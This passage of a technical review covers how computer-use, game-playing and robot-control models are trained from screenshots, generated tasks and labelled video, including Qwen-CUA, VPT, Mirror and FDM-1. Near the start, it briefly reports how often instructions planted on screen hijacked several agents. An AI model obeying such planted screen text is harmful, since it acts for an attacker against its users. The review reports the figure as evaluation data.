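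Qwen-CUA, which Alibaba trained with a published recipe, performs roughly as well as general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It beats Qwen3.7, Alibaba's own general model, by a wide margin on every test, but this is partly because the test settings differed. On Gym-Anything, for example, only Qwen-CUA could reason before acting. Qwen-CUA is still vulnerable to malicious instructions planted on the screen, which succeeded in 16.4% of attacks, compared with 36.6% for Qwen3.7 and 0.7% for Opus 4.8.

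Qwen-CUA has no ablations in the usual sense of tests that remove one part of the recipe and keep the rest fixed. The team changed the data, teachers and tasks together between rounds, and warns that its progress charts are not controlled comparisons. The last reinforcement learning run raised the score on a held-out set of tasks from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%, a modest gain for five days on 512 processors, and the score fell to 76.2% by the end. Applying the recipe to a model with over a trillion parameters raised the OSWorld-Verified score by only 1.4 points, to 87.6%.

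The team also gave the model a command line. On MyPCBench, a test of personal errands across several programs, this cut the average number of turns from 63.6 to 49.1, but the share of tasks completed fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. The team thinks the model hasn't learned when to switch between the command line and the screen. *RecreationWorld* (2026), published a month later, focuses on combining code and screen control and includes a benchmark that covers five platforms.

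Lv and colleagues ran ablations on their 9-billion-parameter model. The full system scored 68.7% on OSWorld. It scored 63.7% without the preference for tasks that the model solved about half the time, and 62.2% without its method for dividing up long histories. The 43.9% reported without the generated tasks is the model's score before training, so the 25-point gap measures the effect of the whole training programme rather than the quality of the generated tasks.

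Their generated tasks covered all ten of OSWorld's application areas, so Wang and colleagues' results are a better guide to performance in unfamiliar software. Their two models gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, but only 3.7 and 2.0 on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training set. Some of the skill carries over, but much less than the headline scores would suggest.

During reinforcement learning, the smaller model also began, without being asked to, to group predictable actions into one turn, such as clicking File, Export and PDF. Its attempts became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. It still checked the screen again when the outcome was uncertain, as with a dialog box. The authors attribute the grouping to the limit on turns, since attempts that ran out of turns earned less reward.

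### A million desktops without annotators

Reinforcement learning improves an agent's performance on whole tasks, but the agent also needs grounding, the ability to find the right place on the screen to click. *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, October 2026) generates training data for grounding from real Linux programs. Its software opens several programs with prepared content, overlaps the windows, and varies the visual theme and screen resolution. It then clicks buttons, menus and other controls and records the screen before and after each click.

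The labels come from the programs' accessibility data, which lists each control's name and position. This data is often incomplete and doesn't show whether another window covers the control, so the system corrects it using the pixels and the window layout. A language model then uses the two screenshots to write an instruction that the recorded click would satisfy. One reviewer checked a sample and found that 99.8% of the labels were correct and 97.8% of the instructions were sound.

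The collection contains 1.2 million screenshots from 19 programs, with an average of 132 labelled elements per screenshot. The largest run used 1,500 simultaneous desktops on ordinary processors and captured about 85,000 screenshots an hour. At that rate, the whole collection would take about 14 hours to capture, not counting the time needed for the instructions.

Gurbuz and colleagues trained four small models on 200,000 examples. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 30.2% to 41.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. That test includes CAD and creative programs that were not among the 19 Linux applications DeskForge ran, so the model had learned more than how those applications look. All four models improved on all five outside tests, though InternVL3.5-8B gained only 1.5 points on average.

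Better grounding also helped with longer tasks. The researchers kept the same planning model and replaced only the model that located its targets. With the trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, the pair completed 50 of 119 tasks in one set of web applications, up from 31, and 15 of 100 in another, up from 3. These scores are low, and 41.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro is less than half of GPT-6 Astra's result. Generated screenshots can improve a weak model considerably, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would help a strong one.

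### How much of the data problem remains

Standard Intelligence's objection that annotators can't supply enough examples no longer holds for screenshot agents as a claim about volume. Qwen-CUA's last reinforcement learning run alone could use up to two million of the agent's own attempts at tasks in five days, nearly as many as all the demonstrations DeepMind paid for in 2022.

Variety is harder to produce because each new program has to run reliably in a form that the system can reset, which takes considerable engineering. Those two million attempts covered at most 40,000 tasks. When Alibaba's team evaluated Qwen-CUA on Gym-Anything, the team completed runs in 97 environments and reported leaving out another 100. Of these, 29 needed Windows or Android, and 71 were Linux environments with incomplete or failed setups, 15 of which the team later repaired. Video has an advantage here, since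 a recording of somebody using one of those programs would have needed no setup.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of volume. Training on 3,000 demonstrations from 80 web applications worked slightly better than training on 3,000 from ten, and increasing the number from the 80 applications to 6,000 helped considerably more. They conclude that volume can't replace variety, but they never trained on 6,000 demonstrations from ten applications, so their experiment doesn't establish this. It does suggest that adding data was still helping. In a separate test, reinforcement learning also kept improving results up to 12,000 tasks, the most they tried.

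Training is also limited by the quality of the checks. When an expert reviewed a sample of attempts for Lv and colleagues, the automatic verdict matched the expert's in 82.5% of cases, so roughly one reward in six was wrong. A check of only the final state also can't distinguish a clean edit from one that deleted the user's work and rebuilt it. Some qualities are hard to write a check for, such as whether a slide looks good or a film cut comes at the right moment. Human demonstrations can teach some of this, but collecting them requires annotators again.

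Continuous movement is almost entirely missing. DeskForge records only clicks and excludes programs whose main view is a single drawing surface, because accessibility data doesn't describe what is inside it. Qwen-CUA's drag action specifies the cursor's endpoint but not its path. The model could trace a curve by holding the button and moving through a series of points, but it writes about 250 tokens per turn on OSWorld-Verified, so a curve through 30 points would take about 7,500 tokens at one point per turn. Reinforcement learning could in principle improve the drawing, since a checker could easily score the finished curve, but the model would still be far too slow to follow anything that moved.

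## Minecraft and robots: control learned from video

Researchers have tested control learned from video mainly in games and on robots, where movement is continuous and the scene changes while the model decides. Games are convenient because people have posted vast amounts of gameplay video online and because games automatically record what the player has achieved. Minecraft has become the standard test. A player starts with nothing in a world made of blocks, gathers wood, makes tools and uses them to get better materials. The most valuable materials, such as diamonds, take many steps to reach.

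### OpenAI's Minecraft player

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method that Standard Intelligence later applied to screen recordings for FDM-1. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. Much of it had a webcam picture or channel logo over the game, or showed the wrong game mode, so they trained a filter on 8,800 labelled images and kept about 70,000 hours. They then paid players to record 1,962 hours of play with every key press and mouse movement logged.

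An inverse dynamics model (IDM) trained on those recordings correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not seen, and its predictions explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. The IDM then labelled the 70,000 hours of video. The team used behaviour cloning on the labelled video to train a half-billion-parameter model to play the game, which took nine days on 720 Nvidia V100 processors.

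The method saves money because the IDM can use later frames to identify an action, which is easier than predicting what a person would want to do, as the player must. With the same recordings, the IDM was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned player. In a smaller experiment, labels from an IDM trained on 100 hours were about as useful as labels from one trained on far more. Baker and colleagues estimated that enough recordings would cost about $2,000.

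The model acts 20 times a second through the ordinary mouse and keyboard, and drags items around the game's menus as a person does. Without further training, it chopped down trees, made planks and occasionally built a crafting table, which players need to make most later items. It built 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training to imitate recordings of people building houses, it built crafting tables far more often and also made stone tools.

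The amount of training video seems to matter a great deal. Models made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, and stone tools only when trained on the full 70,000 hours and then on the house recordings. But the model trained on the full set was also about seven times larger than the others, so the amount of video may not fully explain the difference.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way. A model that started from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably, because collecting even one takes 60 consecutive attack actions, which random key presses almost never produce. An agent that started from the video-trained model got as far as making furnaces. An agent that started from a version trained further to imitate videos of the early game made an iron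 pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

This is strong evidence that video can get a learner past sparse reward, the problem that stalled the early computer agents. The learner still needed 1.3 million episodes, or more than 200,000 hours of play, and a person had to assign a reward to each item. The video-trained player also couldn't take instructions. When the team added video captions to its input, it became only weakly steerable.

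### Learning the controls by trying them

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, do without the labelled recordings. Their system, Mirror, published in October, divides the player into two models. A video planner takes the frames so far and a task, and generates the frames that would come next if an expert were playing. A video-to-action model, which is another name for an IDM, infers the action that would produce them. The division follows from a simple identity:

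p(next frame, action | past frames, task) = p(next frame | past frames, task) × p(action | past frames, next frame)

Ordinary video can train the first factor on the right because that factor contains no actions. The second factor doesn't depend on the task, so the agent can learn it from anything it does, including mistakes. If it turns left while trying to walk forward, it still gets an example of what turning left looks like.

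The video-to-action model starts with random weights. At each step the planner generates the next frames, the model predicts an action, the system adds noise to the prediction, and the agent carries out the action and stores the result. If the agent has never mined a block, the planner keeps generating a frame in which the block breaks, and the agent keeps failing until the noise happens to produce the right action. The model then trains on that success, and the agent can get past the same point in later games.

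The team adapted a 14-billion-parameter Nvidia video model to serve as the planner, using 2,946 hours of video from the VPT recordings. Mirror learned without rewards or action labels. After 140 hours of its own play, it made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of its one-hour games and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%. Dreamer V3, a reinforcement learning agent, made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of games after the same amount of practice, although it had rewards and simplified crafting.

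Mirror never found a diamond this way. With a video-to-action model trained on about 3,000 hours of labelled human play, it found one in 5.5% of games (7 of 128), compared with 0.7% for Dreamer V4. OpenAI's player did much better in 2022, but only after 200,000 hours of reinforcement learning.

The planner takes instructions as text. The self-taught agent succeeded 64% of the time on ten tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as chopping down a tree, in two new Minecraft worlds, compared with 3% for a cloned player given text instructions. For the hour-long search for diamonds, the team wrote rules that check the player's inventory and health and choose the next prompt.

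Ryu and colleagues also tested Mirror on four loosely defined tasks from BASALT, a Minecraft competition. Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts and made an attractive waterfall in 36%, but never built an animal pen or a village house. People succeeded at least 95% of the time on each task. Mirror's percentages all match fractions of 11, so 36% probably means four successes in 11 attempts.

The planner trained on 32-second clips but can use more than five minutes of history. In one test, the agent had to escape from a lake of lava, starting again whenever it died. It escaped 3% of the time when the researchers erased its history after each death, and more often when they kept it.

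Another experiment bears on whether better video prediction gives better control. The team replaced the planner with frames from an expert agent playing a synchronised copy of the game, while hiding the expert's actions. Mirror then found diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. On a set of Atari games, the same change raised it to the expert's level. The researchers suspect that their Atari planner had trouble with fine details such as small projectiles. These results show how much a flawless plan could improve control, but not how much of that improvement the next video model will achieve.

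### One model for frames and actions

*GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single world-action model instead of two separate ones. During play, the model generates only actions and skips the frames. It plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, then replans from the current screen. For each action, it also determines whether the player is moving through the world or using a menu, because the same mouse movement turns the player's head in the first case and moves a cursor in the second.

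The training data consists of VPT recordings, clips centred on notable events, and menu sessions generated by scripts. The model takes a written instruction for each task. It keeps recent frames in some detail and compresses older ones into a fixed number of memory slots.

The table shows success rates on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. Game-TARS and OpenHA are agents built on vision-language models, and Game-TARS was also trained on many other games and on computer use. Fast-WAM is another world-action model.

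| Model | Acting in the world | Menus | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameWAM | 47.5% | 60.0% | 32.2% | 46.6% |
| Game-TARS | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 41.2% | 18.4% | 16.3% | 25.2% |

GameWAM's lead over Game-TARS comes entirely from menu tasks, possibly because its training data included scripted menu sessions. But its successful attempts took fewer actions in every category, averaging 138 to 203, compared with 372 to 406 for Game-TARS.

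The tests that removed parts of the system are more useful. On a smaller set of the tasks, the full model averaged 50.7%. A version trained to predict only actions averaged 35.7%, and one that saw frames less often averaged 36.7%. Removing the long-term memory lowered the average by only four points, and success at acting in the world rose slightly. Scores varied widely within each category, so the memory result could be noise, but the loss from dropping frame prediction is large.

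The model generates each plan from random noise. Guo and colleagues also found that when the system reused the same noise at every replanning step, the player sometimes spun on the spot and completed almost nothing. Drawing fresh noise each time largely fixed the problem.

### Unfamiliar games, and a surprise about robots

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested how well an IDM works on games it wasn't trained on. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. The recording software also works for office programs, but the team chose games partly because they reveal less private information. Training a one-billion-parameter IDM on the recordings cost about $800. The IDM started from a small vision-language model, so it wasn't trained purely on video. It labels actions in recordings but doesn't play games or follow instructions.

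The IDM needs video from slightly after the action it is predicting. Its predictions of horizontal mouse movement had a correlation of 0.80 with the true movement when its input included the screen 100 milliseconds ahead, compared with 0.11 when it didn't.

On six games from its training set, the IDM identified between 61% and 86% of key presses. On Battlefield 6, a shooter it had not been trained on, it identified 48%, compared with 62% for a model trained on that game. On Ogu and the Secret Forest, a two-dimensional game, it identified only 28%, but the specialised model identified just 12%. The scale of its mouse movements in Battlefield 6 was wrong by a factor of more than three until it was given a short sample of labelled play, which let it adjust to the player's mouse sensitivity.

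The team used the IDM to label 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay and then tested whether training on games helps a robot. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, a model's success rate rose from 84.8% to 96.6% after it trained on 259 hours of human recordings. Adding the YouTube data lowered it to 92.2%. In simulated navigation, the score stayed at 75.3% after training on the human recordings and rose to 83.3% when the YouTube data was added.

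Choi and colleagues think that handling objects needs precise examples, whereas navigation benefits more from variety. If so, automatic labels can provide more training data but harm the skills that need precision. On a real robot arm, both versions picked up and placed a cube in 80% of attempts, up from 70%, a difference of only three attempts in 30.

### The same argument in robotics

Robotics researchers have been comparing the two starting points, vision-language models and video generators, more directly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes both approaches. A vision-language-action model adapts a vision-language model to control a robot, and its robot training teaches it only to predict actions. A world-action model adapts a video generator instead and learns to predict both actions and future camera frames.

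The argument for video is that a robot can identify an object without being able to handle it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), which introduces a world-action model called DreamZero, uses the example of untying a shoelace. A vision-language-action model may interpret the request correctly but still fail if nobody has demonstrated that skill on a robot. The survey lists world-action models as worse than vision-language-action models at interpreting meaning and reasoning, and as expensive to run.

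Some of the best results for video come from *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a video generator, pretrained it on about 500 hours of robot recordings, and tested it on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. In one, the robot rebuilt its own gripper in eight stages, fitting parts with a clearance of half a millimetre or less. Flex-π's average success rate was 3.5 times that of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. Flex-π also kept most of its performance when the researchers added clutter and unfamiliar objects.

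But video pretraining can't be the whole reason. Fast-WAM starts from a video generator too, and it did so badly that the team left it out of the two hardest tasks. Flex-π also learns to predict three-dimensional shape and the identity of objects. In a simulated test, adding object features raised its success rate by 6.8 points, and adding three-dimensional shape raised it by another 20.

The advantage also shrinks as robot data becomes plentiful. In simulation, Flex-π did 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as its rivals with few demonstrations, but the rivals largely caught up at 500 demonstrations per task. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, layout and wording of familiar tasks, a vision-language-action model from the Qwen series scored 91.4% to Flex-π's 88.6%, after pretraining on 76 times as much robot data. Video pretraining may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

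Companies are betting on robot control learned from video. Rhoda AI pretrains on hundreds of millions of internet videos, according to Evertiq's *Rhoda raises 450 million to advance robotic intelligence* (2026). RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* reports that the company can then teach a robot a new task with as little as 20 hours of relevant data. Runway has released its world-action model Praxis-1 with open weights, so other groups can test it on their own robots.

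*FLUX 3 x mimic* describes how Black Forest Labs moved into robot control with its video model, FLUX 3. The company trained the model on tens of millions of hours of general video and hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects. When it added action prediction, human ratings of the generated video fell by up to 10%, then recovered after 3,500 training steps. With the robotics company mimic, it built a controller that reacts in 101 milliseconds, which Audi has tested in production work. Black Forest Labs reports that this controller beat earlier vision-language-action models even when the video model stayed frozen and only a small action component was trained on robot data.

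It also offers evidence that better video models make better robot controllers. A change to its training method improved both the quality of generated video and the success rate on simulated robot tasks. But the change was also designed to improve the model's internal representations, so the experiment doesn't show that better video caused the higher success rate. Black Forest Labs itself points out that a good model of the world doesn't help a controller that can't use the information in it.

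In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that video generators designed for making content are unsuitable for robots, so they built LingBot-VA 2.0 for control from the start. In Yan and colleagues' comparison on simulated two-armed tasks, it scored 93.6%, while Flex-π, which adapts an ordinary video generator, scored 94.6%. Both scores are too close to 100% for the test to show which approach is better.

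Other results are less favourable to video. On a robot leaderboard from NVIDIA, π0.5 and DreamZero rank next to each other, with 142 and 140 successes in 420 trials. π0.5 won a further set of 840 trials by 200 to 147, and DreamZero won another set of 220 by 58 to 48.

General models have also begun to control robots. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems built for the purpose, which is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to start from video to control a body.

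### Which comparisons are fair

The table sets out what the main comparisons kept the same.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameWAM with and without frame prediction | starting model and game data | training objective | 50.7% and 35.7% |
| GameWAM and Fast-WAM | game data and test | model design | 46.6% and 25.2% |
| Mirror and a vision-language-action model, finding diamonds | source of labelled human play | starting model, pretraining and use of subgoals | 5.5% and 0% |
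| Flex-π and π0.5 on a real robot | demonstrations of each task | starting model and pretraining | 3.5 times the success rate |
| D2E's robot model with and without game pretraining | starting model | 259 hours of extra training data | 96.6% and 84.8% |

The first comparison is the best controlled, and it supports predicting frames during training. Both versions began from the same model, so it doesn't compare video with language as a starting point. The third and fourth do, but with unequal pretraining. None of the five compares a language-trained model with a video-trained one using equal data and compute. *OpenWAM* raises a similar problem among video-based models, because developers often change the starting model, the training signal and the way the model generates actions at once.

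### What carries over to office software

An inverse dynamics model for office work would need recordings from many programs, because D2E's accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar games. Some of the labelling should be easier than in a game, because a visible cursor shows where the mouse went regardless of the mouse's sensitivity. Ryu and colleagues expect to need a small amount of labelled data for actions that leave no visible trace, such as copying.

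Errors also do more harm in general computer control than in Minecraft. A player can correct a wrong step with another step, but one wrong digit can send a payment to the wrong account. OpenAI's IDM labelled keys correctly 90.6% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, an IDM would get only about 37% of ten-digit account numbers entirely right. Training on many examples can average out random mistakes, but YouTube labels made D2E's robot worse at handling objects, so averaging may not be enough.

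Exact values are also difficult to predict and remember. A decimal point is no bigger than the projectiles that probably caused problems for Mirror's Atari planner, and a planner that draws the next screen would have to draw every figure correctly. GameWAM doesn't draw the screen during play, but it still has to keep the text it will type in memory. A compressed memory may be good enough for finding the way back through a cave, but an invoice number is useless if one digit is missing. A screenshot agent can write the number down in its reasoning.

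The longest Minecraft runs also had help with planning. OpenAI rewarded each item on the way to the pickaxe, and Mirror followed subgoals chosen by hand-written rules. Such help is possible because Minecraft has a fixed order of tools and materials, but preparing a company's accounts involves decisions that depend on the contents of the documents. Ryu and colleagues expect vision-language models to take over the planning and video models to handle the detailed control, a division similar to TaskFrame's.

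Movement is the skill most likely to carry over directly to computer control. Dragging a clip along an editing timeline or tracing an outline in a drawing program resembles these games more than filling in a form does. Flex-π can produce a new set of actions in about 60 milliseconds, and a computer-control model that fast could correct a drag before releasing the mouse button.

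## FDM-1: a computer-control model trained on screen recordings

Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, applied the method behind OpenAI's Minecraft player to ordinary computers. It announced the resulting model, FDM-1, in February 2026 and answered readers' questions on the programmers' forum Hacker News (2026). No other published model appears to have learned computer control from so much video without starting from a language model.

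FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", a term researchers usually use for a model that predicts the next state of the world. FDM-1 instead predicts the next action, so it isn't a world-action model, and this may hurt its performance. GameWAM did much worse in Minecraft when Guo and colleagues trained it to predict only actions.

### From 40,000 hours to 11 million

In the first stage, employees and contractors ran an app that recorded their screens and logged every key press and mouse movement, according to TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Devansh Pandey. Standard Intelligence trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on 40,000 hours of these recordings, froze it, and used it to label 11 million hours of internet video. In the last stage, the team trained FDM-1 to predict each action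 in the labelled videos from the frames and actions before it.

The company cites a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings, but it trained FDM-1 on only part of it and hasn't published how much.

OpenAI's estimate for its Minecraft recordings works out at about $20 an hour. At that rate, 40,000 hours would cost $800,000 and 11 million hours $220 million. Automatic labelling therefore makes an 11-million-hour collection affordable for a start-up. The largest AI companies could pay $220 million if they thought the recordings were worth it, so the shortage of recorded actions is partly due to budget.

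Storage was expensive too. Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, reports in its post *Standard Intelligence* that the team set up a 30-petabyte cluster in San Francisco for under $500,000, about a twentieth of the price of renting from a large cloud provider.

### Labelling with hindsight

Someone who copies an invoice number may not paste it until a minute later, so the IDM processes all the frames in a stretch of video together, including those after each action.

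It fills in the labels using masked diffusion. During training, the system hides recorded actions and the model learns to restore them from the frames and the actions still visible. To label a new video, the system starts with every action hidden. The model estimates how likely each possible action is at each position. The system accepts the most confident estimates, leaves the rest hidden and runs the model again, repeating this over 16 steps.

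With the invoice, the model might first label the letters typed one at a time, because each letter appears as its key is pressed. A whole number that appears at once is almost certainly a paste, so the model could label that next. The paste makes it likely that the number was copied when it was highlighted earlier, so the model could then label a copy at that moment.

The team first tried models that looked only at the past, then models that looked both ways but used simpler training objectives. One of the latter made typing errors extremely often. A member of the Standard Intelligence team offered the intuition that a video often has more than one correct set of labels. Timing is a likely example. If the "a" in "Park" could have been typed in either of two neighbouring frames, a model that labels each frame separately may put it in both or neither, producing "Paark" or "Prk". A model that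 commits to one action and then looks again can avoid this. One reader asked for numbers to support the comparison, but the team described only the order in which it had tried the methods.

### Turning mouse movement into tokens

Like a language model, FDM-1 produces tokens, but its tokens stand for inputs to the computer. Each key press, key release and scroll event gets its own token. Mouse movement is harder to represent because the cursor can move in about eight million different ways between two frames on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

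The team splits each mouse movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, scales each part to the width or height of the screen, and sorts it into one of 49 bins, which gives 2,401 possible combinations. Bin width grows exponentially with the size of the movement, so bins are narrow for the small movements people make most often and wide for large ones.

The company hasn't published the bin boundaries, but an example shows how binned movements can still be precise. Suppose 24 bins cover each direction, from one pixel to 1,920, and a separate bin means no movement. Each bin then stands for a movement about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the nearest bin can differ from the intended movement by up to about 18%. A sweep of 1,000 pixels might stop 180 pixels from its target. The next movement would bring the cursor within about 32 pixels, the next within six, and so on, until it arrives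 in about five frames, or a sixth of a second. People use a mouse in a similar way, making one fast movement and then a few small corrections.

The team also tried equal bins, which required too many tokens, and polar coordinates (a distance and an angle), which became too coarse too quickly. FDM-1 learns to predict both each mouse movement and where the next click will land. The company says predicting the click makes the cursor's path more accurate.

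### Fitting 100 minutes into a million tokens

A model can only act on what fits in its context, and video fills the context quickly. Standard Intelligence describes its video encoder, which turns frames into tokens, as the piece missing from earlier attempts.

The encoder fits 100 minutes of video at 30 frames a second, or 180,000 frames, into one million tokens, which is about 5.6 tokens per frame. The company says that vision-language models use a million tokens on a single minute of video, or about 556 tokens per frame. This hundredfold difference matches the advantage the company claims over OpenAI's encoder. It claims a fiftyfold advantage over the best previous encoder.

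Training would hardly be possible without this compression, which reduces the 11 million hours of recordings to about 6.6 trillion tokens, comparable to the amount of text used to pretrain a large language model. At 556 tokens per frame, the same recordings would come to 660 trillion tokens.

A page of dense text won't fit into one frame's 5.6 tokens, even though each token is a list of numbers that can hold more than a fragment of a word. But neighbouring frames in a screen recording are mostly identical, and a page that stays in view for ten seconds spans 300 frames, or about 1,700 tokens. Text that scrolls past quickly is harder to capture because it gets fewer tokens.

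The team trained the encoder without human labels, on a task it calls masked compression, then tested whether the encoder preserved enough detail to transcribe text. It learned transcription about 100 times faster than a basic vision transformer, a standard type of image model. That is a weak baseline, because commercial models use encoders already trained on huge numbers of images.

The hundredfold figure is also a poor guide to how FDM-1 compares with screenshot agents, because none of them takes 30 screenshots a second. At 556 tokens per screenshot, a million tokens hold 1,800 of them. At one screenshot every five seconds, that covers 150 minutes of work, compared with FDM-1's 100. Agents often keep far fewer, and Qwen-CUA's harness keeps at most 20. Still, the company's statement that agents built on vision-language models can't act on more than a few seconds of context is true only if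 they have to process continuous video. The encoder's advantage over screenshots is that it also captures what happens between them, such as the path of a drag.

### Acting without reasoning

FDM-1 writes no reasoning before it acts, which helps make it fast. Standard Intelligence measured 11 milliseconds from capturing the screen to carrying out the action, about a third of the length of one frame. To achieve this, it put the processors and the virtual computers in the same cloud region and wrote its own software for delivering mouse and keyboard input. Speed also matters for accuracy, because the model never encountered lag in training. A product that controlled a customer's own computer over the internet would have to cope with delays that these tests avoided.

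FDM-1 should also be cheap to run. One Nvidia H100 processor can control 42 virtual desktops at once, so if an H100 rents for $3 an hour, running the model costs about seven cents per desktop per hour. Claude Fable 5 cost several dollars per successful task in Browser Use's trial, but it completed most of the tasks, and nobody knows how many of them FDM-1 could complete.

The company has about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts to prepare the model to follow instructions. Even when counted with the video tokens for the whole collection, transcripts make up about one token in six, excluding action tokens.

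At launch, FDM-1 had not yet learned to follow instructions. When a reader asked whether people could prompt it or whether it only predicted the next action, the team said it planned to train the model on instructions soon. FDM-1 therefore continued whatever was happening on the screen, much as early language models continued a passage of text. It could not take a request such as "fill in this form with the surname Park", whereas every screenshot agent starts with such a request. OpenAI's Minecraft player had the same weakness.

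### What the company's own tests found

Standard Intelligence built six kinds of test, covering typing, verbal memory, symbolic memory, hitting targets with the mouse, operating interface controls, and computer-aided design (CAD). It trained models on either the contractor recordings or the automatically labelled video and compared them at checkpoints during training, with 5,000 attempts at each task per checkpoint. With that many attempts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of only about 1.4 percentage points.

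The automatically labelled video gave better results than the contractor recordings on targets, symbolic memory and interface controls. It also improved typing and verbal understanding, but more slowly than the recordings did, which the company thinks is due to errors in the labels. Choi and colleagues had seen a similar split in robots, where automatic labels helped with navigation but hurt object handling. A slightly wrong mouse path can still reach the button, but a wrong letter has to be deleted.

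It is unclear which source would win on typing in the long run. The contractor run ended early because the model had begun repeating recordings, and the labelled video was still producing gains. The comparison is good evidence that an IDM's labels can be worth training on, since the contractor recordings lost on three kinds of test despite having perfect labels. The company's broader claim that its labels reach "near parity" with contractor data obscures a clear difference between pointing and typing.

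The attempts were also short. The company's testing system runs over a million attempts an hour on 80,000 virtual computers, so each lasts less than five minutes on average. According to the announcement, FDM-1 needs long context to become a coworker in CAD, finance and engineering, but none of the published results shows the model using something it saw an hour earlier.

### A gear, a bug and a car

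In the CAD demonstration, FDM-1 makes a gear in Blender by extruding the faces of a many-sided shape, or pulling them outwards, to form teeth. The team did no special training on Blender, but gave the model a few examples of the operation in its context and "checkpoints on each step". The team also used forking virtual machines, which can save a computer's complete state and start any number of new attempts from that point.

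Checkpoints can greatly increase the chance of finishing a task. Suppose a gear needs ten extrusions and the model gets each one right half the time. An unbroken run would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If somebody saved the computer's state after each success and retried only the next step, the gear would take about 20 extrusion attempts on average. Standard Intelligence hasn't published the success rate for unbroken runs, so the video is evidence that the model can perform the operation, but not that an engineer could leave it to make a gear.

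In the second demonstration, FDM-1 finds a bug in an imitation banking app by fuzzing, which here means exploring as many different states of the app as it can. Fuzzing suits the model because it requires no instruction and a wrong click does no harm. The team said the task was easy for FDM-1 because the model is very good at exploring websites. The announcement calls the model "uniquely good" at fuzzing but doesn't compare it with any alternative, even a program that clicks at random.

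The car got the most attention. The Information reported in April that people in San Francisco's South Park neighbourhood had seen a Toyota RAV4 driving with a laptop on the dashboard, running the model. To provide training data, a team member had driven the car there for about 45 minutes, steering with arrow keys. After training on this data, FDM-1 steered the car round a block through a web page, but it didn't control the brake or the accelerator. Pandey said in the interview that the model was not a general self-driving system and that nobody should trust it unsupervised. One reader complained that the car had passed too close to a pedestrian.

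Only the driving demonstration included a control, a model with the same video encoder but no training on internet video. The team tested how well each model could predict whether the driver would press left, right or nothing. FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy, well above the other model, and improved faster as it received more driving data. Random guessing would score 33%, but always answering "nothing" might score more, because a driver on a straight road mostly presses nothing.

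Learning from screen recordings therefore helped FDM-1 with steering, which the team attributes to the video games in its collection. But steering a car with two keys is weak evidence of whether the model could do a task such as preparing an expense report.

### No shared test, and no successor

Standard Intelligence gives no score for FDM-1 on OSWorld-Verified or any other benchmark that outsiders use. A reader on Hacker News asked for a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, and got no reply. The team told another reader that it had lots of secret benchmarks. It also said it thought people should measure a model's computer skills as they would a person's, with long games and chores such as marking emails as spam.

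FDM-1 has no OSWorld score because each task begins with a written instruction, and a model that can't follow instructions can't take the test in its ordinary form. This limitation also weakens the claim in the announcement's title, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The model can output almost any action a person takes with a mouse and keyboard, but six private tests and three demonstrations can't show whether it can choose the right actions in any program.

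The company's first planned products don't need instructions either. TBPN Digest describes a feature for mechanical engineers modelled on Cursor, a code editor in which programmers press Tab to accept a suggested edit. An engineer would begin a repetitive job, such as extruding the teeth of a gear, and press a key to have the model continue. A general version would do the next 5, 10 or 60 seconds of work in any program. This is a sensible use of a model that predicts what a person will do next, because the person has already shown it the task and is there to undo mistakes. Agents that take a request in words and work alone would come later.

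Pandey also left open the possibility of starting a future model from a language model to improve its reasoning, though this isn't the company's main strategy. If the company did this, the series would no longer test whether a model can learn computer control from video alone.

In February, the team hoped to scale up within a month or two and then offer an API or license the model. As of early December 2026, the team appears to have released no successor or public product, and no outside group appears to have published a test of FDM-1. Over the same period, Claude models' scores on OSWorld-Verified rose from about the human level to well above it.

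### Whether data is still the limit

Standard Intelligence says FDM-1 has moved computer use from being limited by data to being limited by compute. If so, training longer on more processors should keep improving the model without new videos, and better data should matter much less.

The results on mouse control fit this claim. The company ran out of contractor recordings but not labelled video, and it still has unused hours in its collection.

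Typing was an exception. The model learned it faster from recordings with correct labels than from those labeled by the IDM, so label quality was holding it back. Training on more video can't remove an error that the IDM makes every time. When a reader asked about unfamiliar programs, the team acknowledged one such weakness, which is that the IDM has trouble with shortcuts that exist in only one program, but said that general interface skills still showed promising trends.

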